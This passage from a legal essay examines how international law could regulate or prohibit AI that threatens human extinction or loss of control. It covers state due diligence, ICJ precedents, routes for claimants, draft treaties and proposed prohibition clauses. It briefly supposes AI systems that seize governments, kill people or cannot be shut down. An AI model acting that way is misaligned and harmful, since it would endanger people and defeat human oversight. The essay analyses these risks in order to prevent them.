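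A state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to the environment of another state. As with seabed mining, this is a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee that no such damage will occur. The state needs laws, procedures and enforcement that cover both private and public operators, and it must check that they work. Wealthy states with capable institutions must do more than poor ones.

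In paragraph 275, the Court said that a state must do more as the probability and severity of a harm, considered together, increase. A small chance of an enormous harm can therefore require as much care as a large chance of a moderate one. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", partly because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had established the danger beyond dispute. Governments have no comparable finding on extinction from AI, so an advocate would have to rely on the severity of the harm.

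The Court treated precaution as part of this duty and as a guide, "where applicable", to what due diligence requires. It held that a state fails in its diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. Trouwborst (2009), in *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law*, argued that precaution has absorbed the older principle of prevention in environmental law. The Court treated the two as separate principles, but the result is much the same for a government deciding on a licence.

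Some states had argued that they cannot be held responsible for private companies' emissions. The Court replied in paragraph 428 that a company's conduct need not be attributed to the state, because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate. It also said that granting licences to explore for fossil fuels may be wrongful. By the same reasoning, a government could not defend its failure to regulate an AI company by saying that the state had not built the AI itself.

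A claimant also does not have to wait for a disaster. In paragraph 433, the Court observed that a state can be responsible "whether the act causes harm or not", and that causation matters only when somebody claims reparation. If harm were required first, nobody could sue over extermination, because no claimant would be left.

#### Is a dead population environmental harm?

In 2025 the Court stated the duty in terms of the environment because the General Assembly had asked about the climate. This leaves open whether the duty also covers an AI system that kills people without harming the environment.

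An advocate could argue that people are part of the environment, since the Court has described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". This argument probably works for a virus that spreads through air and water, but it is strained for an AI system that kills people by shutting down hospitals.

A better argument is that the duty was never only environmental. The Court traced it partly to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which did not concern environmental harm. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. It said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

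The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm also cover harm to "persons, property or the environment". They include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. However, they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and they are not a treaty. The customary duty probably applies to an AI system that could kill people in other countries, though no international court has held this.

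### A licence with a 5% risk

Suppose a rich state requires a licence to train very large AI systems. A company applies. The government's advisers report that the system would probably speed up medical research but has a 5% chance of causing the extermination of humanity. The minister grants the licence. Has the state broken international law?

With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of killing nearly all of them amounts to roughly 400 million expected deaths. Almost no activity that states license carries a comparable risk, so the standard of care must be near its maximum. The state cannot plead ignorance, because the warning is in its own files, as it was in Istanbul, and it cannot plead a lack of money either.

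Before deciding, the government had to have the risk properly assessed and to notify and consult the states that might be harmed, which here means all of them. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant. If the minister told nobody, the state has probably already breached these procedural duties, but that alone may not breach the duty to prevent harm. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, published by the European Society of International Law, notes that in *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice did not accept Argentina's argument that breaching the procedural duties also breached the substantive ones.

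The licence also needs conditions. The state could require outside testing, training in stages, protection against theft and a right for inspectors to stop the work. It must then enforce these conditions and review them as knowledge improves.

Whether the duty to regulate becomes a duty to prohibit depends on how far those conditions reduce the risk. If they reduced it from 5% to one in a hundred million, the expected deaths would fall to 80, and the state could probably allow the training, as states allow nuclear power stations. If the advisers reported that no known safeguard would lower the risk, refusing the licence would be the only effective means left. The minister has full power to refuse, so a state that must use all the means at its disposal would have to prohibit this particular system.

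The government might reply that a rival state will build the same system anyway. In a 2007 case about the duty to prevent genocide, the Court held that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. The danger also grows if several states act on the rivalry argument. If five states each licensed a system with an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In its climate opinion, the Court required states to consider such cumulative effects.

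The government might point to the medical benefits. Suppose the system would save ten million lives a year, and making it safe would take another ten years. Waiting would then mean 100 million deaths, far fewer than 400 million. If making it safe took fifty years, waiting would mean 500 million deaths, which would favour granting the licence. An advocate could answer with the Court's call for due regard to the interests of future generations, since extermination would also kill people not yet born today. On the conditional reading, though, only those born before the disaster would count.

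The government's most practical reply would be to find other advisers. If a second panel put the risk at 0.001%, the minister could rely on that estimate. The Court said states' compliance must be judged objectively, but judges have no accepted way to decide between two such estimates.

A prohibition that comes from due diligence therefore lasts only as long as the estimate behind it. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by contrast, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence outright. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open in their conclusion, but earlier in the article they write that states should not authorise AI products until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". For the most advanced systems, that would in effect be a ban.

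If the state in the example trained the system itself, the right to life would apply directly, because governments may not take life arbitrarily. Druzin and colleagues argue that no scientific or military aim could be proportionate to the extinction of humanity. They are surely right about extinction itself, but a government would say that it had risked that outcome without choosing it.

### Where the other forms drop out

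*Loss of control* meets only part of this test. The right to life would apply if AI systems took over hospitals and power grids and people might die as a result, but not if everyone was safe and well fed. Druzin and colleagues rank losing control to an AI that promotes human welfare as "not catastrophic", even though humankind would be "stripped of agency". The duty to regulate that they argue for is a duty to keep people alive. An advocate might cite the Human Rights Committee's phrase "life with dignity", but the Committee uses it mainly for conditions such as hunger, disease and homelessness. A complaint about lost self-government belongs under Article 25 of the Covenant, which covers taking part in public affairs, and courts have not developed a duty of precaution under that article.

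The customary duty is somewhat more useful across borders. If a company in one state released a system that seized control of a neighbour's government, the seizure would violate the neighbour's sovereignty, and *Corfu Channel* protects the "rights of other States" without requiring deaths. If the company's state knew of the danger and did nothing, it would have difficulty defending its inaction. But the duty does not help citizens whose own government loses control of its systems at home.

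Under *gradual displacement*, it is hard to find any harm the law recognises. In its remarks on cumulative effects, the Court accepted that many small and lawful acts can together create a risk that states must prevent, but those acts must still lead to significant harm. An office that replaces its clerks with software injures nobody in the relevant sense, and nobody loses their life when a couple decides against a third child. The Commission's draft articles would exclude most of these effects anyway, because lost jobs and influence are not physical consequences.

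*Chosen succession* falls outside the right to life as long as the last generation dies naturally, because Article 6 protects living human beings and gives nobody a right to be born. Between states, consent generally prevents an act from being wrongful, so a government that had agreed to the handover could not complain that others had permitted it. A government that had refused could still invoke the duty to prevent harm, and demand safeguards at the border, if a neighbour's chosen successor threatened its people. But the neighbour's own decision to be replaced would breach neither that duty nor the right to life.

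## Finding a claimant and a court

States must take care to prevent harm and protect life before anyone has died, but somebody has to invoke these duties in time. People who are not yet born cannot sue. Humankind has no legal standing of its own either, because only states may be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. The International Seabed Authority acts for mankind, but only over minerals on the seabed. The claimant must therefore be a state, a UN body or a living person with a present right.

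### Living people

Suppose a nurse in Bristol learns that a company in London is about to train an AI system that its own engineers consider dangerous. Whether she can bring a claim against Britain depends on the particular treaty. The International Court of Justice said in its 2025 climate opinion that the general rules on state responsibility do not settle whether individuals can claim.

If the British courts turn her down, she can complain to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, but she would have to show that the danger affects her directly. Druzin and colleagues note that in 1997 the court rejected a complaint about a new licence for a Swiss nuclear power station because the people who lived nearby had not shown a "specific, grave, and imminent danger" to themselves. A complaint about an AI licence could easily fail in the same way.

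In 2024, however, the same court let an association of older Swiss women complain about their country's weak climate policy, although it rejected the complaints of four individual members. The nurse would therefore do better to join an association. But the judges relied on the special features of climate change and might not extend the ruling to AI.

People in the United States and China have no such court. The UN Human Rights Committee hears individual complaints only against states that have joined an optional protocol to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has not joined the protocol, and China has not even ratified the Covenant.

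If people voted to let AI replace humanity, the obvious claimants would be those who voted against it, because each would lose a present right to take part in public affairs. If everyone voted in favour, no living person would have a reason to complain.

### Obligations owed to all

Extermination threatens every state, so any government could claim on its own behalf. A claimant is harder to find if an AI system takes over one country and leaves the others alone, because the government that ought to complain is no longer in charge. Another state would have to sue on that country's behalf, and Ethiopia and Liberia lost the South West Africa cases in 1966 because they had no legal interest of their own.

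The Court changed direction in 1970, when it said that some obligations are "the concern of all States". In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, filed in November 2019, The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury, but the Court rejected the objection in 2022 because all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide. It had already ordered Myanmar in January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia filed, to protect the Rohingya while the case continued. A claimant who wanted to stop an AI training run would need an order at least that fast.

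The Gambia relied on a treaty, but the Court's climate opinion applied the same idea to customary law. It held that states owe the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm to the climate and the rest of the environment to all other states, so any of them may invoke a breach. A state that hasn't been injured can't claim compensation for itself, but it can demand that the breach stop, that the responsible state guarantee not to repeat it, and that the victims receive reparation.

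This limit would matter little to an advocate on AI, who would not mainly be seeking money. The Court also said that stopping a breach may require a state to revoke the administrative measures that constitute it. Those measures could include a licence to train an AI system.

The Court treated the duty as owed to all because states have a common interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". States surely have at least as great a common interest in human survival, though it isn't a commons of this kind. If a loss of control is imposed from abroad, the right of self-determination is a safer basis for a claim, because it is already on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms.

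### Why the United States and China are out of reach

Even a state with the right to invoke an obligation can bring a case only against a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The leading authority is the *East Timor* case of 1995. Indonesia had occupied East Timor and made an agreement with Australia to exploit the oil under the sea nearby. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia over the agreement. The Court agreed that every state owes the duty to respect self-determination to all others. It still dismissed the case, because it could not judge Australia's conduct without first judging Indonesia's, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction.

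States can accept the Court's jurisdiction for legal disputes in general, through a clause in a treaty, or for a single case. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua used it to sue over American support for rebels. The People's Republic of China has never made such a general acceptance. Both countries joined the Genocide Convention but refused to be bound by the clause that let The Gambia sue Myanmar. Nobody can therefore take either country to the Court over AI without that country's consent.

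An advocate might look for a defendant that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Britain and the Netherlands both have. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. But *East Timor* would be an obstacle to a claim that the Netherlands was helping a reckless American AI programme, since the Court would probably have to judge the United States first.

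Nicaragua is attempting a claim of this type against Germany, which it accuses of "facilitating genocide" in Gaza by supporting Israel. As *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports, Germany told the judges in September 2026 that they had no jurisdiction. The court's ruling should help show whether an advocate could sue an AI developer's suppliers instead.

One minor procedure does apply to the United States. When it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, the United States agreed that other parties that had accepted the same procedure could file complaints against it with the Human Rights Committee. The Committee can offer to mediate and write a report, but it cannot order a state to do anything.

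### The Marshall Islands cases

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to take all nine nuclear-armed states to the Court. It asked the Court to declare that they had failed to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith, as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. It did not ask for money. It argued that this duty to negotiate had also become customary law, and so bound the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

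Six of the nine had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction: China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The Marshall Islands invited them to appear voluntarily. According to the foreword of Cançado Trindade's *The universal obligation of nuclear disarmament* (2017), China declined and the other five ignored the request. That left Britain, India and Pakistan as respondents.

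On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had breached the duty. It held that no dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because nothing showed that the three states knew, or must have known, that it was accusing them of a breach. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear-armed states at a conference in Mexico in February 2014, but the Court found the statement too general. The judges split eight to eight on this point in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The vote in the other two cases was nine to seven.

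*Dissenting opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2016) argues that neither the Court's Statute nor general international law requires a state to give notice before it sues. The judge thought the disagreement was plain, because Britain had voted for years against General Assembly resolutions calling for disarmament talks, which the Marshall Islands wanted. He also called it "truly extraordinary" that, in a 2011 case between Georgia and Russia, the Court had found that a dispute arose only after open war had begun. If judges took the same approach to AI, they might not find that a dispute existed until after a disaster.

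The rest of the dissent is about the survival of humankind. Cançado Trindade argued that nuclear weapons are illegal under peremptory norms, and that on such a question the law comes from human conscience, which stands above the will of individual states. It would be a mistake to build a case about AI on this argument, however natural that would seem to an advocate, because the Court's jurisdiction depends on that same will.

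His objection about notice is more persuasive, and eight of the sixteen judges in the British case, including him, thought a dispute existed. A state can also avoid this problem by writing to the British government before suing it over an AI system, naming the system and the duty, and waiting for a refusal.

But sending the letter would also give Britain time to exclude the claim. In 2017 Britain changed its acceptance of jurisdiction to require six months' written notice of any claim and to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent. Britain can change its terms again with immediate effect, so it could use the notice period to exclude disputes about AI.

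### How Vanuatu got its opinion

An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent because it has no defendant. The UN General Assembly can ask the Court any legal question, but a single state cannot, as a Verfassungsblog article on the climate request points out. A government therefore has to persuade other states to support the request.

The climate request began in 2019 with law students at the University of the South Pacific. According to Courtoy's *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague*, they formed a group called Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and convinced the government of Vanuatu to support the request. Vanuatu then assembled a core group of 18 states, including itself. The UN General Assembly record lists Bangladesh, Germany, Morocco, Singapore and Uganda among them, so the request was hard to dismiss as the project of a few islands.

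On 29 March 2023 the Assembly adopted Resolution 77/276 without a vote, with 132 states as co-sponsors. The Court held two weeks of hearings in December 2024, and one of the students' leaders, Cynthia Houniuhi, spoke there as part of Vanuatu's team. The United States, China and Russia also took part. One participant objected that the Court would be making law if it answered. The Court replied that it only states existing law, and that it would refuse to answer only for "compelling reasons". It gave its opinion unanimously on 23 July 2025, nearly 28 months after the request.

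The opinion is not binding. *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (UN News, 2026) reports that the Assembly adopted a resolution to follow it up in May 2026, with 141 votes in favour, 8 against and 28 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, but China did not.

An advisory opinion can still have legal effects. Britain refused to let the Court decide its dispute with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands in an ordinary case, but in 2019 the Court advised that Britain had unlawfully separated the islands from Mauritius. Two years later, in a sea boundary case, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on that opinion to treat the islands as belonging to Mauritius. An opinion on AI could likewise help a later claimant, particularly in a national court that has jurisdiction over the developer.

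Speed is a bigger concern, since six years passed between the start of the students' campaign and the opinion. The Court can work faster, as it did when it took seven months to answer the Assembly's urgent request of December 2003 about Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory.

### Nobody has asked about AI yet

No government appears to have proposed a request about any form of AI replacing humanity. The nearest proposal is in *Autonomous weapons*, a September 2025 article in a University of Aberdeen postgraduate journal. It calls on the Court to rule on weapons that select their targets without a human decision, through either a case between states or an advisory opinion, which could consider whether to prohibit the weapons.

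The Assembly has done some of the groundwork for that narrower question. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states affirmed that the Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to such weapons. A request limited to weapons would probably attract more votes than one about AI replacing humanity, but the answer would not cover a civilian laboratory.

Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) suggests that drafters of a treaty against dangerous AI study the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals rather than states. The court has no crime of endangering humanity with AI, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

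### A draft question

A sponsor could start with this text:

> Having regard in particular to the right to life, the right of self-determination and the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm:
>
> (a) What must States do, for the sake of present and future generations, about AI systems being developed within their jurisdiction that could foreseeably kill most human beings, or permanently deprive a people of control over its government?
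>
> (b) Do these obligations ever require a State to prohibit such a system?
>
> (c) What are the legal consequences if a State fails to meet these obligations, even if no harm has yet occurred?

This question covers only the most dangerous systems, unlike the broad question about nuclear weapons that the Court answered in 1996. Part (b) is directly about prohibition, because the Court could answer a general question about duties by discussing only regulation.

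The sponsor would also need a preamble explaining its request. In 1994, the reason states gave was that nuclear weapons "pose serious risks to humanity", as quoted in United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024). For AI, the sponsor could draw on remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, reproduced in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*. He said that the Charter's concern for succeeding generations gives the UN a mandate on long-term global risks, and that AI "poses just such a risk".

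Other governments may rewrite the question. *Three goals of states as they seek advisory opinions from ITLOS* warns that a request may never pass the Assembly, or may pass in a form its sponsors did not intend. A state with a large AI industry could propose deleting part (b) or adding a paragraph on the right to benefit from new technology. But it could not veto the request. The 1994 request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, although most of the nuclear powers opposed it.

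### What the Court could answer

On extermination, the Court could confirm, without making new law, that states must regulate AI companies with due diligence, assess the risk and consult others, and that a state can breach these duties before anyone is hurt. It might add that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. On part (b), an advocate can reasonably expect at most a conditional yes, that a state must prohibit a system if no lesser measure would control the risk.

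The Court would not say which systems meet that condition. In the climate opinion it declined to decide whether any particular state was responsible, and it would be very unlikely to rule on a particular company's model. It would also need a source of facts. Before the climate hearings, the judges met scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings governments had already accepted. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and a clear finding from that panel on the risk of extinction would strengthen the request more than any clause on future generations.

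The part of the question about control of government is riskier. The Court could say that no state may let its companies' AI systems seize power in another country. It would have much less law to draw on if a government lost control of its own AI systems at home, and might answer in a sentence or two about human rights.

The draft question deliberately leaves out gradual displacement, because a question broad enough to cover it would also cover ordinary office software and falling birth rates. Many governments would vote against such a broad question, and the Court would probably find no obligation it could state.

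Chosen succession is the hardest case to phrase. The words "deprive a people" suggest a loss against their will, so the Court could answer the whole question without mentioning consent. A sponsor could add "with or without its consent", but the Court would then have to decide whether self-determination includes a right to give up self-government forever. If it said yes, successionists would have a better precedent than any they have now.

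## Drafting an express prohibition from these precedents

An advisory opinion can only state existing law, which barely covers gradual displacement or chosen succession. Governments would have to agree on a new rule to close those gaps, and they could use clauses on future generations and humankind as models. Several people have already drafted treaties on dangerous AI, but they borrowed mostly from arms control.

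### Two draft treaties

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of extinction from AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The preamble begins with alarm at the prospect of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The researchers modelled it on the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combines fear of nuclear war with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. They did not mention future generations. The omission matters little if the threat is extermination, since the living would be the first to die.

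Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, and each must prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Because nobody knows which step would go too far, the parties also agree not to do work that would "materially advance" towards it. They must help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop development in states that have not joined. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is milder, because it only bars nuclear-armed states from handing over their weapons or helping others to make them.

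The researchers' other precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, in which states banned a weapon before armies began using it. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so it depends on purpose, as does the Oviedo Convention's use of the word "aim". The researchers rejected a purpose test because a company might build superintelligence by accident. Under Article II of their draft, anyone who trains an AI system beyond the agreed limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. Annas and his co-authors wanted to reverse the burden of proof in a similar way for genetic experiments.

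Two years earlier, Miotti (2023) proposed a comparable ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Both drafts limit how many computing operations a developer may use to train a system.

| | Miotti | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in the preamble | A disaster for "all humankind" | "The deaths of all people" |
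| Systems banned for their abilities | AI at or above human level | AI able to carry out "the destruction of humanity" |
| Training banned | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²⁴ operations |
| Training under supervision | Above 10²¹ operations | Above 10²² operations |
| Who runs it | A new international agency | A council led by the United States and China |
| End of the ban | The agency has "compelling evidence" that it can build such AI safely | AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

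The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. The 2025 researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many. Miotti's ban on human-level AI also covers much more than the later draft. A government could plausibly argue that some products on sale in 2026 already perform at a human level in "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and that their makers would have to withdraw them. The 2025 definition avoids this problem, but the only conclusive test of whether a system can destroy humanity is too dangerous to run. So in practice, both bans depend on the limits on computing.

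In the 2025 agreement, each party "does not develop" superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "shall not develop" instead. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law, but their wording is better here because lawyers take "shall" as a sign that states meant to bind themselves.

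### What happens when AI becomes safe

Both drafts propose temporary restrictions. The 2025 researchers would lift them once experts agreed on reliable ways to make superintelligence do what people want. Governments could then lawfully build an obedient superintelligence, and nothing in either draft would stop them from handing it their powers. The bans would delay a voluntary handover to AI and then make it more attractive, because voters would have less to fear from an obedient superintelligence.

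While they last, the bans work well against extermination. They would also prevent many losses of control, since a system able to destroy humanity could probably take over a government. But a weaker system might manage that too. Gradual displacement could continue under the 2025 agreement, because the researchers want people to keep using today's AI and would allow exceptions for products such as self-driving cars. The researchers also suggest that leaders might keep the restrictions until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. Miotti's draft would slow displacement more, because firms could not use human-level systems at all.

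*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines how such agreements might end. Most proposals are for agreements that would eventually end, though some people think that nobody should ever develop certain kinds of AI. Most of the older treaties Finke looked at, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, have rules on how a single state may leave, but none has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke recommends letting a state leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about that long.

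A rule against replacing humanity needs different terms for ending than a rule against unsafe AI, because a safe and wise system could also replace humanity. The drafters could leave out any right to withdraw, as the UN Charter does. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state could then leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied that right. But governments that are unsure about AI would be less willing to join a treaty they could not leave.

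### The deadline for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines concentrates on a few prohibitions. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began at the UN in September 2025. Its more than 300 prominent signatories want governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The organisers do not endorse particular red lines, but two of their examples are relevant. One would ban AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission. The other would ban systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of them. Both protect human control more directly than the draft treaties do. However, the second ban would allow a system with a working off-switch that nobody wants to use, so the ban would not prevent gradual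 displacement or chosen succession.

In early December 2026 there is still no such agreement, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline, though they have shown more interest than a year ago. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and asked UN members to explore creating an international institution, but did not propose a prohibition.

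The next day, Donald Trump rejected international control of AI in a speech to the General Assembly, calling it a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

In November, French President Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris Call, whose supporters promise a common framework for evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the first signatories. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories did not agree on shared limits to risk, and CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. The United States and China did not sign. By 23 November, Macron was speaking of 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

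That day, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked UN members to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks. He wants them to finish within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timetable would end eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December. Discussions about risk management also fall short of the more modest goal the campaign's organisers had set for 2026, a General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement to start negotiations on red lines.

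The organisers argue that states have made such agreements before. They cite as one example the 2005 UN declaration on human cloning, which they credit with a "crucial global norm". That description is too generous, because fewer than half of the UN's members supported the declaration.

### A duty to consider a ban

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, already mentions a ban. Under Article 16(4), each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law.

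Article 16(4) is operative but weak. Each party decides for itself whether a use is incompatible, and a party complies even if it assesses the need for a ban and concludes that none is needed. The article covers uses of AI, and the convention excludes national defence and most research and development. A company could therefore train a superintelligence, and its government would have nothing to assess under the article until somebody used it.

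Yet Article 16(4) protects the functioning of democracy, which the draft treaties hardly mention. Suppose that a ministry has followed AI advice for twenty years and no official can explain its decisions any more. A party could well find this use incompatible with democracy, even though nobody's life is in danger and the system is far from superintelligent. Parties also do not have to wait for an unlawful act. Article 16(4) is therefore a better model for addressing gradual displacement than either draft treaty.

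### Omnicide and postericide

Treaties bind states, but a few individuals decide whether a company builds a dangerous system, so some people want to make endangering humanity an international crime.

*Omnicide* means killing everyone. The American philosopher John Somerville made the word better known during the Cold War by applying it to nuclear war. The crime has no agreed legal definition. The obvious model is genocide, so the conduct would be killing human beings and the mental element an intent to destroy humankind. Very few people have that intent. A director who accepts a 5% risk of extinction to develop medicines does not, and neither does someone who builds a successor and expects the last humans to die peacefully of old age.

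The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed the crime of *postericide* in a 2017 article, *Endangering humanity: an international crime?*, mainly with climate change in mind. It covers any conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. Nobody has to die first, so a prosecutor could act in time. The mental element is either intention or recklessness, where recklessness means knowing about an unacceptable risk and going ahead anyway.

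The director in the example would be at serious risk of conviction for postericide, though a court would have to decide whether a 5% chance makes a project "fit" to cause extinction. The crime might also cover the builder of a successor. Extinction does not require killing, and someone who builds a system so that humanity can hand over the planet and die out intends that result. Her defence would be that voters freely chose it and she only made it possible. If the last people lived on under AI rule, she would not need that defence, because humanity would not be extinct. Gradual displacement has no obvious defendant, since no single employer's software endangers the species.

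Neither crime exists yet. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so the court's member states would have to add the crime and make an exception that allows conviction for recklessness.

### A first draft of the clause

A prohibition on replacement could begin "Each Party shall", as in an operative clause, and borrow the verbs of the 2025 agreement and the word "humankind" from the Climate Convention:

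> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent the development or use of any AI system that could replace humankind.

A ban on replacing humanity may not cover every case of *extermination*. Suppose an AI system releases a virus that kills everyone, and the power stations fail a month later, shutting it down. Nothing has taken humanity's place, so a lawyer could argue that the system destroyed humankind without replacing it.

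Whether the prohibition covers loss of control depends on what "replace" means. An AI government that left people alive would replace them as rulers but not as a species. A court could use the preamble to choose between these meanings, and a line there about self-government would support the first.

*Gradual displacement* escapes. Each of a hundred thousand office programs replaces a few clerks, and none of them could replace humankind.

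The sentence probably covers chosen succession, because it has no exception for consent. A successionist government might still claim that AI continues humankind and so does not replace it.

The hard cases reveal other problems. If nearly everyone has a brain implant connected to AI a century from now, somebody may argue that the implants have replaced humankind. If a company sells AI companions so charming that the birth rate halves, the word "could" might bring them under the prohibition, and a government that wanted more babies would have an excuse to interfere in people's private lives.

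Negotiators may then try to define "humankind", which is dangerous. Defining it as all beings capable of reason would exclude newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, and might include AI. Requiring an unaltered genome would exclude the twins whose genes He Jiankui edited. Governments have often treated some people as less than human, and a treaty should not give them a new way to do it. It is safer to leave the word undefined, or to add only that nobody ceases to be human because of how they were conceived or altered. A court would then have to decide whether digital copies of human minds count, but leaving that question open is better than risking a definition that excludes people.

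A population that consents to its replacement presents the opposite difficulty, because many opponents of replacement also believe in choice. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has support from trade unions and religious groups. In *Say No To Reckless AI*, Ekō, a campaign group that endorsed the declaration, asks people to support two principles: humanity must remain in control, and humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI. These principles conflict if people choose to delegate every decision for ever, so the drafters have to decide which one prevails.

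### The revised clause

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any development or use of AI that creates a real risk of human extinction, or of permanently ending human control over government, even if the people affected consent.

The wording "human extinction" covers the virus, because the clause then applies whether or not anything takes humanity's place. But it does not strictly cover a disaster that leaves ten thousand survivors. This omission matters less than it seems, since a system that might kill nearly everyone usually also creates some risk of killing everyone.

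The draft now has separate wording for loss of control. The phrase "human control" resembles the wording that leaders of Germany, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates accepted in September 2026, but rule by a dictator with an army of obedient machines would still count as human control. "The power of people to govern themselves" would exclude that kind of rule, but one-party states would probably refuse to sign. The word "permanently" also leaves a loophole, because a government could give an AI system all its powers for ten years, renew the arrangement each time, and insist that nothing was permanent.

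Changing "could" to "creates a real risk" excludes ordinary software and AI companions from the clause, which also does not cover enhanced people because they remain human. But a minister could again look for advisers who put the risk at 0.001%. The treaty would therefore need an annex with limits on training and a presumption like the one in the 2025 agreement, and the parties would have to revise the limits often. Miotti proposed a review at least once a year.

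The last six words are the most controversial, because they stop a nation from doing something its people want. A successionist government could argue that they make the clause void, since self-determination is on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, and no court has decided the point. The best reply is that the law does not let a person sell himself into slavery, even willingly, because he would lose the freedom that made his consent worth respecting. A people that hands over its government forever gives up that same freedom, both for itself and for those who voted against the handover or are born later.

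The clause would stop one country, or most countries, from choosing to let AI replace humanity. But if every party wanted that, they could repeal the clause first, because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all agree. Preventing this would require a peremptory norm, which drafters cannot create just by writing a treaty.

The revised clause still does not cover gradual displacement, except perhaps in its last stage. Adding "alone or together with other conduct" would cover more of it, but the clause would then apply to half the software in every office. It would be better to add a separate duty to review, modelled on Article 16(4):

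> Every five years, each Party shall assess whether people could still run its essential public services without AI, and shall publish a plan if they could not.

This would make a government admit how far displacement had gone, but it would not stop displacement. A state could publish a plan every five years and never carry it out.

### The case against any such clause

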